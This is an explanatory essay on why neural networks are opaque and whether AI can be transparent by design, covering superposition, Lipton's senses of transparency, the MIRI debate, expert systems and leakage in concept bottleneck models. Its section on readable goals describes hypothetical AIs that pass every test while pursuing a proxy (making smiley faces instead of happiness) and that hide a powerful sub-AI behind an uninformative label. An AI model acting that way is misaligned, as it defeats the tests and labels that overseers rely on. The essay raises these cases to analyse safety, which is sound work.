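# Transparent-by-design AI: can capable systems be built so that people can understand them?

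## What makes an AI system opaque, and what would a transparent one look like?

Most of today's capable AI systems are neural networks. These programs turn an input into an output through long chains of additions and multiplications, using numbers called parameters that an automatic training procedure has set. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, often has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Its engineers can print them all out and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to work out what happens inside networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People call systems like this opaque, or black boxes.

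Opacity is a safety problem because tests only cover the situations that testers thought of. A system can pass every test for reasons that won't hold in other situations, and people can't check what goal it is pursuing if they can't tell what it is computing. Some researchers respond by analyzing the insides of networks that have already been trained. Others propose building systems that are transparent by design, meaning that the builders arrange the processing so that people can inspect it. People disagree about whether capable systems can be built this way, partly because they use "opaque" and "transparent" in different senses.

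### Parameters that nobody wrote

In ordinary software a programmer writes each step and can say what it is for. The programmer of a neural network writes only the layout (how many layers, and how they connect) and a score called the loss, which measures how bad the outputs are. Training starts from random parameters and runs the network on a small batch of examples. For each parameter it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then it moves all of them a small step in the helpful direction:

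θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L is the loss on the current batch, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. Training repeats this update a very large number of times.

End-to-end training adjusts all the parameters together in this way towards one final objective, without people specifying what the steps in between should mean. Suppose a network predicts whether people will repay their loans. An engineer building the system by hand might first compute the ratio of debt to income and then use it. The trained network might contain that ratio too, or it might contain only part of it, mixed with other quantities and spread over forty units. The loss depends only on the final output, so it is the same in either case if the predictions are equally good.

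A single unit (or "neuron") sometimes stands for something recognisable, but this seems to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The paper attributes this to superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so one neuron helps represent several features.

A small example shows why that can work. Let f₁ be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let f₂ be 1 if the text mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. The network has room for only one number, so it stores h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer recovers the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). For a French text without dogs, h is 1, and for an English text about a dog, h is −1. Both features are recovered correctly in each case. The method fails only for a French text about a dog, where h is 0 and both features are read as absent. Researchers call this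 kind of error interference. If both features are rare, they seldom occur together, so the network can store two features in the space of one with few errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that when two features are stored in one dimension, the fraction of information lost by a decoder of this kind shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer, whereas a purely linear decoder always loses at least half of each feature's variance.

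*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features are rarely active, networks of this type represent more features than they have dimensions. Anyone inspecting such a network neuron by neuron sees numbers that each have several unrelated meanings.

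Superposition is a good account of one obstacle to reading a network, but it is still a hypothesis about the largest ones. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats it as observed fact in large models because researchers have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model whose internal vectors have far fewer dimensions than that. This inference is valid only if the extracted features are really the model's own. There is reason for caution, because Shi and colleagues report that extraction tools whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations. They also point out that neurons can respond to several features without any superposition, if the network's feature directions don't line up with its neurons. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language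 Models* (2026) argues that some of the overlap between features is useful, because related features point in similar directions and the angle between them encodes the relation.

### Opaque to whom?

The standard philosophical definition of opacity predates current AI systems and comes from a paper on scientific simulations, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, "given the nature of X". What counts as relevant depends on the process and the person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

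Someone can overcome the weaker kind of opacity by studying harder or getting access to the code, but essential opacity remains because human minds can't follow the process. According to Humphreys, essential opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists currently have to simulate. The old simulation would be no easier to follow, but nobody would need it. Transparent design similarly tries to replace the unreadable process with one that people can follow.

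A June 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber applies the idea to language models: neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an output in real time, and it isn't obvious that they always could afterwards. For AI systems, it helps to define "relevant" by purpose. Here, a system is opaque when people cannot know the parts of its processing that are relevant to explaining or predicting its behaviour.

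Some of this opacity comes from sources other than neural networks. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical training among the people affected, and the characteristics of machine learning algorithms together with the scale at which they operate. People could already remove the opacity that comes from secrecy and lack of training. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, June 2026), an essay that makes a similar three-way split, gives the example of nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed a denial, and about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. Anyone with those two figures would have known that something was wrong, and getting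 them doesn't require looking inside the model.

Transparent design addresses only the opacity that remains when a competent person has full access to a system. It does not prevent secrecy, because a company can keep a readable model secret as easily as an unreadable one.

### Is it just size?

Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, has examined five properties that various authors have blamed for making neural networks opaque even to a competent person with full access. Networks are big. They are continuous, passing along graded values and not just yes or no. They are nonlinear, so doubling an input need not double its effect. They are instrumental, in that their parameters have no defined meaning. And they are incremental, because they learn from a sequence of small random batches.

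Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it turns a given input into its output. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. To test whether a property causes opacity, he adds it to a model that everybody accepts as transparent and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He starts from either a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, or a small naive Bayes classifier, which combines one simple probability per input.

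Size can make a model's inference opaque, since nobody can take in a decision tree with a million nested questions, however plain each one is. It doesn't make training opaque, because each number in a huge naive Bayes classifier is still a simple statistic of the data. Continuity doesn't make a model opaque, since naive Bayes is continuous and can be understood. The same is true of nonlinearity, since decision trees are nonlinear, and the most common nonlinear function in neural networks works much like a tax that starts above a threshold. In Søgaard's view, instrumentality doesn't cause opacity either, because a hidden unit is just a combination of inputs, as mass is shorthand for volume times density. Incrementality doesn't affect inference, since a network that got the same parameters from a random draw would be just as hard to understand. It does make training opaque, even in a network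 with two parameters, unless the algorithm is guaranteed to reach the same result whatever the order of the data.

That leaves size as the only one of the five sufficient to cause inference-opacity. Søgaard conjectures that no small model is inference-opaque, though he concedes he has no proof that size is the only cause. If he is right, designers who make a network discrete or linear gain little unless they also make it much smaller. Ordinary pruning leaves networks far too large, since removing 95% of a million parameters still leaves 50,000.

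The verdict on instrumentality is the doubtful one. Unlike mass, a hidden unit that computes 0.7 times age minus 1.3 times blood pressure has no name and no role outside the formula. A person can do the sum correctly without knowing what the unit is for. Whether the unit counts as transparent depends on which sense of the word is meant.

### Three senses of transparency, and four systems

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three senses of transparency that people had been conflating. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, for instance, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution.

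The distinctions are easiest to see in concrete systems. The small network in this table has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, which gives it thirteen parameters.

| System | Can a person simulate it? | Does each part have a meaning? | Do people understand the learning procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 5 nodes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree, 10,000 nodes | A single prediction, but not the whole | Yes, node by node | Yes |
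| Neural network, 13 parameters | Yes, with pencil and paper | Inputs and output only | No |
| Large language model | No | Inputs and outputs only | No |

A five-node tree has two questions and three possible answers, so a doctor could memorise it. The tree with 10,000 nodes has about 5,000 questions, but if it is well balanced, any one patient passes through only a dozen or so of them. Lipton suggested that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the tree and the other on the length of a path through it. A doctor could check why the big tree classified one patient as high-risk, but could not say which sorts of patient it classifies as high-risk in general, which is usually what matters for safety. In practice, people keep trees simulatable by limiting their depth, as the experiments in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) do.

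Even when each part of a model has a meaning, that meaning can depend on what else the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Somebody who read a positive weight in isolation could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

A small neural network can be simulatable without being decomposable or algorithmically transparent. A patient person can work out its output in a few minutes, but its hidden units have no assigned meaning, and training from a different random start may well produce different parameters. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a taxonomy of the field, treats any simulatable model as automatically having the other two properties, which is true of the five-node tree but not of this network. The network also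 supports Lipton's remark that a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Calling a model "transparent" therefore conveys very little unless the designer specifies which of the three senses they mean.

A large language model fails in all three. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses each of them once per word needs about 100 billion multiplications for every word, and a person doing one per second would take roughly 3,000 years to finish the first word. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* defines algorithmic transparency more loosely, as the mathematical process from input to output being fully open to scrutiny. Any language model with published parameters arguably meets that standard, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

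### Explaining afterwards, or building it in

Humans have none of these three kinds of transparency either, as Lipton points out. We rely instead on the reasons people give after they have decided. The machine equivalent is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a model after training. One such method highlights the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive. Another fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour near a single case. These methods are attractive because the original model keeps all its predictive performance.

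An explanation of a model's decision may be plausible but wrong. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another, trained on human players' explanations, produced the commentary. The commentary model learned to imitate how people explain moves, but nothing in its training required the commentary to reflect why the first model had chosen a move.

The commentary lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. An inherently interpretable model is meant to be faithful because its own computation serves as the explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a criterion for telling such designs from post-hoc methods. The interpretable parts must lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output.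 If a lending model displays "high debt" as its reason for refusing a loan, lowering that internal quantity should move the decision towards approval. If it has no effect, the displayed reason did not produce the refusal. The same check applies to features that researchers find in ordinary networks because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network may not use a feature that people can describe well in words.

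Being on the path is necessary for faithfulness, but it is a weak condition because almost every parameter of an ordinary network meets it too. The criterion is useful only if the parts are also labeled accurately and little important information bypasses them. Gao and colleagues count designs as intrinsic even if they let information flow through a side channel to preserve performance, and accept that these designs lose some fidelity. In such a model, "high debt" may be a true but minor reason for the refusal.

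Faithfulness is not enough by itself either. A complete list of a language model's parameters is a perfectly faithful account of its computation, but it is useless to a human reader. Søgaard compares explaining a large network to summarising a long novel, since a shorter summary has to leave more out. All post-hoc explanations of large networks face this trade-off. A transparent design avoids it only if the computation itself is short or regular enough for a person to understand.

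## Is opacity a design choice or a consequence of capability?

Researchers disagree about whether a highly capable system could use computations that people can follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long held that AI could have been built with methods people understand, but that the field chose other methods. His critics reply that any system with the same abilities would be about as hard to understand.

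### The case for choice

The argument's premises are that people fully understand some very capable algorithms, and that AI researchers ended up with unreadable systems because they put performance ahead of understanding. Its conclusion is only that a more readable route to the same abilities may exist, and that nobody has found it because few people have looked.

Minimax search, which plays games such as chess, is a good example of a capable algorithm that people understand. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on down to a fixed depth, where it gives every position a score. It then works backwards. The value V of a position s depends on the positions s′ that one move can reach:

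V(s) = the largest V(s′) on the program's turn, and the smallest V(s′) on the opponent's turn

Suppose move A allows replies worth 5 or −3 to the program, and move B allows replies worth 1 or 2. A good opponent would choose the reply worst for the program, so A is worth −3, B is worth 1, and the program plays B. With a refinement called alpha-beta pruning, a program that has already valued B at 1 can drop A as soon as it finds the −3, without examining any remaining replies to A. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a search of this kind.

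Anyone who follows the example knows why the procedure finds good moves in any game of this type. But the moves are only as good as the scores at the bottom. Chess experts helped design Deep Blue's scores, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, got its scores from a neural network. The essay *limits to legibility* points out that AlphaGo could show the sequences of moves it had searched, but not the most important part of its reasoning, the learned sense of which positions are promising.

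Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the transcript of a 2013 meeting, includes an exchange about Deep Blue between Yudkowsky, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei doubted that Deep Blue was very opaque, since anyone could look through its search tree and summarise the replies it expected. Steinhardt said that even if its reasoning isn't all that transparent, people are confident it won't create an army of nanorobots. Yudkowsky answered that this was because Deep Blue only modelled a chessboard and wasn't powerful enough to reason beyond it. That seems right, and it makes chess a poor guide to how much readability contributes to safety. A readable algorithm with abilities across many domains would support the premise much better, but nobody has built one.

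Yudkowsky judged the field's priorities by how researchers worked. He said they look for an algorithm that works, then try to see inside it, and if that proves hard they give up "and use it anyway". Steinhardt thought the two activities were interleaved, because people have to debug an algorithm to get it working, and they can't debug it without seeing some of what it is doing. They eventually agreed that performance was the main pressure. Yudkowsky also had the impression that neural networks had "lost" and that people now wanted transparent internals, but Steinhardt told him that neural networks were the hottest thing in the field. Over the next decade, researchers continued to put performance first, as Yudkowsky had claimed, but neural networks spread instead of giving way to more transparent methods.

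The claim about priorities can't settle the dispute, though. If readable methods never reach high capability, researchers who want performance will end up with opaque systems whether or not they also care about readability. Better evidence would be a readable method that people abandoned even though it worked just as well, or the results of a serious attempt to put readability first.

In *2018 update our new research directions*, MIRI's director, Nate Soares (2018), announced a search for an alternative to gradient descent (the usual way of training networks) that would be "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". The new methods were meant to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, though not necessarily as fast or convenient, and they were not to be a return to hand-written symbols. MIRI kept the technical details private, and Soares warned that the algorithms wouldn't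 be able to sort cat pictures from other pictures anytime soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to keep it as their main effort. He wasn't sure whether their execution was to blame. A few years of unpublished work by one small group is weak evidence that the goal is impossible, but it does count against the idea that a readable alternative would be easy to find.

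Computer security gives a separate reason to hope for such a route. Engineers who need a provably secure program restrict how they write it, rather than trying to prove it secure afterwards, because even tiny programs can have properties that nobody knows how to prove. One such program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Every number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do. Training could produce computations like this inside a network, whereas a restrictive enough construction method could exclude them. The dispute is over whether a method that restrictive could still produce general intelligence.

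### The case for inevitability

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argues that there are probably no alternatives to today's networks that are much more readable. The title refers to a common complaint that the huge blocks of numbers inside these networks are inscrutable.

1a3orn's argument begins with the claim that general intelligence is probably connectionist, meaning that it requires a massive number of simple, uniform, connected units. Animals that evolved intelligence separately all did so by adding neurons. Humans evolved large heads even though they make birth dangerous, and flying species that can't carry the weight pack smaller neurons more tightly. Engineers spent decades on specialised systems for vision, speech and translation, but fairly simple networks overtook those systems within a few years. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's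 "bitter lesson" is a generalisation from cases like these. 1a3orn doesn't present this evidence as proof.

The evidence that capability requires opacity varies in strength. Evolution never selected brains for being readable, so the lack of a readable brain is weak evidence. The engineering record is stronger evidence, because the people who built the older systems understood them and had every reason to want them to succeed. One broadly capable system with a different structure would refute the claim. Confirming it would require a theory of intelligence that explains why the units are necessary, and 1a3orn concedes that nobody has developed one yet.

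If intelligence has to be connectionist, 1a3orn thinks matrices are the most readable form of it that we know to be possible. Neurons in a brain fire without a common clock, which usually makes a process much harder to analyse. In an analogue device, measuring the strength of even one connection could be a major task. By contrast, the parameters of an ordinary neural network are a digital file that anyone can copy and inspect. Critics object that the comparison is a guess, because nobody has an artificial brain-like network of comparable ability to try to read.

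1a3orn is most confident that models are hard to understand because of their subject matter. A model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 must represent almost everything people write about, and those representations will be hard to understand at first, whatever form the model takes. Researchers could in principle test this by building two models that predict text equally well, one an ordinary network and the other made of parts designed to be understood, and letting people study the insides of both. If those people could predict the second model's responses to new inputs much better than the first's, then structure would matter as well as subject matter.

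"At first" is an important qualification. 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 who is discouraged by tables of the stars' movements, calls the movements inscrutable, and recommends another approach. Kepler would derive his laws from those same tables. In Humphreys's terms, the opacity isn't essential. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, likewise rejects the idea that black-box software must make important decisions inscrutable.

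Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, is less hopeful about what study would find. He thinks somebody could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until "eventually it looks like noise". One of his reasons is a theorem by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. The complexity of a sequence or a program here is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

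The core of the proof is short. Take any predictor p of sequences of 0s and 1s, and construct a sequence x by always writing the opposite of what p predicts next. The predictor gets every digit of x wrong. But a program for x needs only a copy of p and an instruction to flip its answers, so for some small constant c,

K(x) ≤ K(p) + c

If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then x must be more complex than n, so K(p) > n − c.

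The theorem is sound, but its implications for readable AI are less clear. The sequence x is constructed specifically to make p fail, whereas the world isn't designed to defeat any particular predictor. Complexity here also refers to length, and something long can still be readable, as an encyclopedia is. Wyeth further argues that a file compressed as far as possible looks random, so if understanding is a kind of compression, deep knowledge should look random from outside. But that would follow only for a system that compressed its knowledge to the limit. A designer could use extra memory for order and labels, much as an encyclopedia uses pages for headings and an index.

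### What happened when people wrote the knowledge by hand

A reply to Wyeth's essay raises a problem for anyone who wants readable AI. If facts such as "tires are usually black" are in the source code, people have to write down an enormous number of them, and the code becomes a mess because the world is complicated. If they aren't, the code must define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm may well be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky has always called GPT-3 inscrutable.

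Two long-running projects relied on people writing the facts down. Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON around 1980 to turn customers' orders into complete, workable computer configurations. XCON was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. A rule might install a power supply if a cabinet had room for one and a device inside needed power. XCON started with fewer than a thousand rules. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to about 6,200, that roughly half changed every year, and that the system was getting harder to change.

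An engineer could read any one rule in a minute, but the rules had no fixed order. Each became eligible whenever the state of the configuration matched its conditions, so anyone adding a rule had to work out which others it might trigger or pre-empt. In Lipton's terms, XCON was decomposable but not simulatable, like the decision tree with 10,000 nodes, and it didn't have the tree's short path from question to answer. It was still far from a black box, because engineers could find a faulty rule and rewrite it, which nobody can usefully do with a single parameter of a language model. Many rules changed because Digital's products did, which gives some support to 1a3orn's view that complexity comes from the subject matter.

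Cyc was far more ambitious. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense in a formal logical language, and the collection eventually reached tens of millions of statements. So many statements can't all be consistent, so Cyc's builders divided them into contexts. For example, vampires don't exist in general, but they do in the context of *Dracula*. When Cyc answers a question, it can show the chain of statements that led to the answer. Each statement stayed readable on its own, but the procedure for drawing conclusions, which was supposed to be simple, grew complicated. Lenat and Gary Marcus explained in 2023 that general-purpose logical reasoning was much too slow over so large a collection, so the team added specialised reasoning modules, eventually more than a thousand of them.

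Even the statements may be readable largely because of their names. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, describes a small causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which makes the pavement wet. The diagram looks clear, but replacing the names with random strings leaves the reader to work out what each node stands for, as with a neuron, even though the mathematics is unchanged. A name like "sprinkler" can also mislead people into thinking they know what the node tracks when nobody has checked.

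One reader of Wentworth's post agreed with the point but thought the title went too far. The reader argued that a readable method with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but that nobody could understand either if the figures were a trillion and a quadrillion. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* raises the same worry about logic-based AI, which is usually more transparent than statistical AI. A system of 200 rules may be clearer than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but it's uncertain whether that still holds at 100,000 of each, since people can at least query the probabilistic network for the probability of a given claim. XCON and Cyc suggest that large rule collections stay readable in pieces, but neither came near the breadth of a modern language model, so they can't show what would happen at that scale.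 A fair test would be to remove the names from part of a large hand-written system and see whether outsiders could work out what the unnamed items mean more easily than they could for a network's features.

### Which part has to be readable?

Yudkowsky wanted people to explicitly write the rule that determines a system's goals and the procedure by which it modifies itself. He expected the goals to be about a tenth of the work, and making sure they survived self-improvement to be the rest. He never asked for the facts to be in the source code too. In the 2013 conversation, he said he would be basically happy to put a learned vision system into a safe design, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the vision system formed beliefs but made no decisions.

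Yudkowsky argued that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals. A system that believes things fall upwards will make failed predictions, and it will either correct itself or stop working. If somebody changes a tenth of its goals, no observation will contradict the change. He gave the example of an AI that pursues smiles and at first can get them only by making people happy. It passes every test, but once it is powerful enough to produce smiley faces directly, it does that instead, and nobody is any happier. The AI had always understood the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers had misunderstood its goal. Steinhardt and Amodei thought such an AI would be strangely built and doubted that anything so brittle would become powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had achieved its goal both before and after it gained the power to make smiley faces.

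If he is right, much of the argument that opacity is inevitable doesn't apply, because a system could have vast, unreadable knowledge and a short, readable goal. The plan requires the two to be separable. When the dispute resumed on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, one participant listed what early safety research had assumed: that people could detach an AI's decision procedure from its knowledge, that the procedure would be much shorter than the knowledge, and that it would come closer to a simple ideal as systems improved. Training a language model instead produces a single network in which knowledge and decision-making are mixed together. This shows that end-to-end training doesn't separate them, but it doesn't rule out a design that would. A direct test would be to detach a capable system's decision procedure, connect it to a different body of knowledge, and see whether people could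 predict what the combined system does.

Understanding the learning algorithm is not enough to know what the trained system will pursue. Everyone who trains a language model knows what the loss rewards, but that doesn't settle the system's goals. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up pursuing things merely correlated with that, such as sweet food, and invented birth control. Wyeth suspects that even the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem, so he doubts that elegance alone would make a system much safer.

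A readable goal may not be enough either, because it has to refer to things in the world, and the system's concepts of those things are part of its learned knowledge. A doctor understands "keep the patient healthy", but how the system pursues that goal depends on what it has learned to count as healthy. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem with plans. Suppose people ask an AI for a way to cure malaria, and its design includes a small, powerful second AI labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". People could read that label without learning that the part is a powerful AI. Amodei replied that they could ask the AI to predict the plan's results, and that these predictions would eventually differ from those for a plan without the second AI. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, unless someone had tried to make the AI safer by preventing it from looking more than a year ahead.

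## Did neural networks claimed to be interpretable live up to the claim?

Several kinds of neural network raise Yudkowsky's worry about uninformative labels, because their builders train them in the usual way but assign human meanings to certain parts. A unit may be named after a visual attribute, or a stored image patch may represent a feature the network is supposed to detect. These networks are small enough to experiment on, so researchers could check whether the labels describe what the parts do.

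### A bottleneck made of named concepts

A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee looks for things like bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then combines them into a grade. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to work in the same two stages. One network, g, turns an input x into a score for each concept on a list that people have drawn up. Another, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

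ŷ = f(g(x))

The layer of scores is the concept bottleneck. The builder makes one by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, then adding a concept loss that penalises each unit's errors in predicting its concept. Preparing the data takes the most work, since people have to label the concepts in the training examples as well as the answers.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two halves. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, so f meets g's imperfect scores only at test time. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

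task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 the concepts drop out and training is end-to-end.

They tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Knee grades (0 to 3), root-mean-square error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
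| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy slightly on birds and not at all on knees. The concept scores were also accurate, with about 3% of the bird attributes wrong on average. When Koh and colleagues moved the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched their species, the joint model misclassified 48% of them and the standard network 63%.

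An expert can also correct a concept score, and the model then uses the corrected score to compute its answer. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the error in knee grades from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one model, where joint training gave the knee concepts very little weight, replacing the scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse.

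### What the decimals carry

If a model gets worse when its concept scores are replaced with the true values, the scores must have been carrying information other than the concepts, which researchers call leakage. This can happen because many datasets label each concept yes or no, while the scores are decimals, which can hold extra information.

In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the two concepts can't tell them apart. Some invented numbers show how the classifier can manage anyway. Suppose g gives every cat 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail, and every dog 0.94 for fur and 0.96 for tail. Anyone reading the scores sees an animal with fur and a tail, which is correct. Meanwhile f computes

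s = 100 × (fur − tail), and the probability of a cat = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

For a cat, s is 2 and the probability of a cat is 88%. For a dog, s is −2 and the probability of a cat is 12%. The difference between the two decimals indicates the species, although neither decimal's name refers to it.

Joint training favors this leakage. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss on the scores is 0.1026 for 0.95 and 0.95, which leak nothing, and 0.1027 for the leaky pair. But the leaky pair lowers the loss on the answer from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.13. If someone then looks at a photograph of a dog, confirms that it has fur, and sets that score to 1, s becomes 100 × (1 − 0.96) = 4, and the model gives a 98% probability that the dog is a cat.

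Real models behave similarly. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the knee model with a single concept in the bottleneck. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.80, so that concept alone predicts the grade poorly. The jointly trained model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as good as its 0.42 with all ten, so most of the information it used must have come from something other than the concept. Independent training didn't produce this effect.

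Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, and found that "wing pattern" drew on the whole bird and "leg color" on almost anything except the leg. This is weaker evidence, because saliency maps are themselves post-hoc explanations and, as they concede, may not be suited to this test. The bird data may also partly explain the result. Koh and colleagues had cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as black-winged. A network can predict such labels well by recognising the crow, without using any information from its wings.

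Concept scores can leak information even when g is trained without the answers to the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", the task was to tell odd digits from even, and the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so f should have scored 50%. It scored 69%, even though g had finished training before f was trained. A score for "is a 4" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and a 9 and a 0 lie at different distances. Any graded score contains some of this information, even if training doesn't reward the network for including it.

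### Can leakage be prevented?

The obvious fix is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that when a dataset's concepts are irrelevant to the answer, rounding brings accuracy back down to about 50%, as it should. But rounding doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image, much as twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one object from a million.

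Rounding also lowers accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues tried to recover it. They had each concept prediction take the earlier ones into account, so that a model that had predicted "scales" would stop predicting "fur". On the bird photographs, this model got every concept right 81% of the time and the species right 82% of the time. A jointly trained model with decimal scores named species just as well but got every concept right for only 0.1% of the photographs. (With 112 concepts, this can happen even when the average error per concept is low.) They also added a side channel of extra yes-or-no units, which training could use freely, for information that the named concepts lack. Interventions still worked, and the model could also predict without the side channel when someone needed an answer based only on the named concepts. Nobody knows what the units in the side channel mean, but they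 aren't labelled as concepts such as "fur".

More recent work has tried to measure leakage directly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a concept's score reveals about the answer with how much its true value does:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is its score, and y is the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example above, knowing that an animal has fur does not reduce uncertainty about whether it is a cat or a dog, so I(c; y) is 0. Knowing whether the score is 0.96 or 0.94 removes all of that uncertainty, so I(ĉ; y) equals H(y) and the leakage is 1, the maximum.

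Ordinary accuracy figures can miss these problems. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on an artificial task, and both got about 99% of the concepts and answers right. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true values, while the other did 30 percentage points worse. Across eight datasets, models with higher leakage scores tended to lose more accuracy in this test, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Putting more weight on the concept loss reduced leakage in models with decimal scores but never removed it, and too much weight made training fail.

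A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model is readable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measure to four designs, training each one once. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.05 and the worst design 0.11. The best scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Leakage estimates can also be unreliable. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to compute it. They tested it mostly on synthetic data.

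Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain everything about its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information, so a unit could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss. To fix this, they add a penalty for anything in the unit that the true concept doesn't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two values would still be easy to tell apart, but the noise would hide a difference as small as the one between the cat's fur and the dog's.

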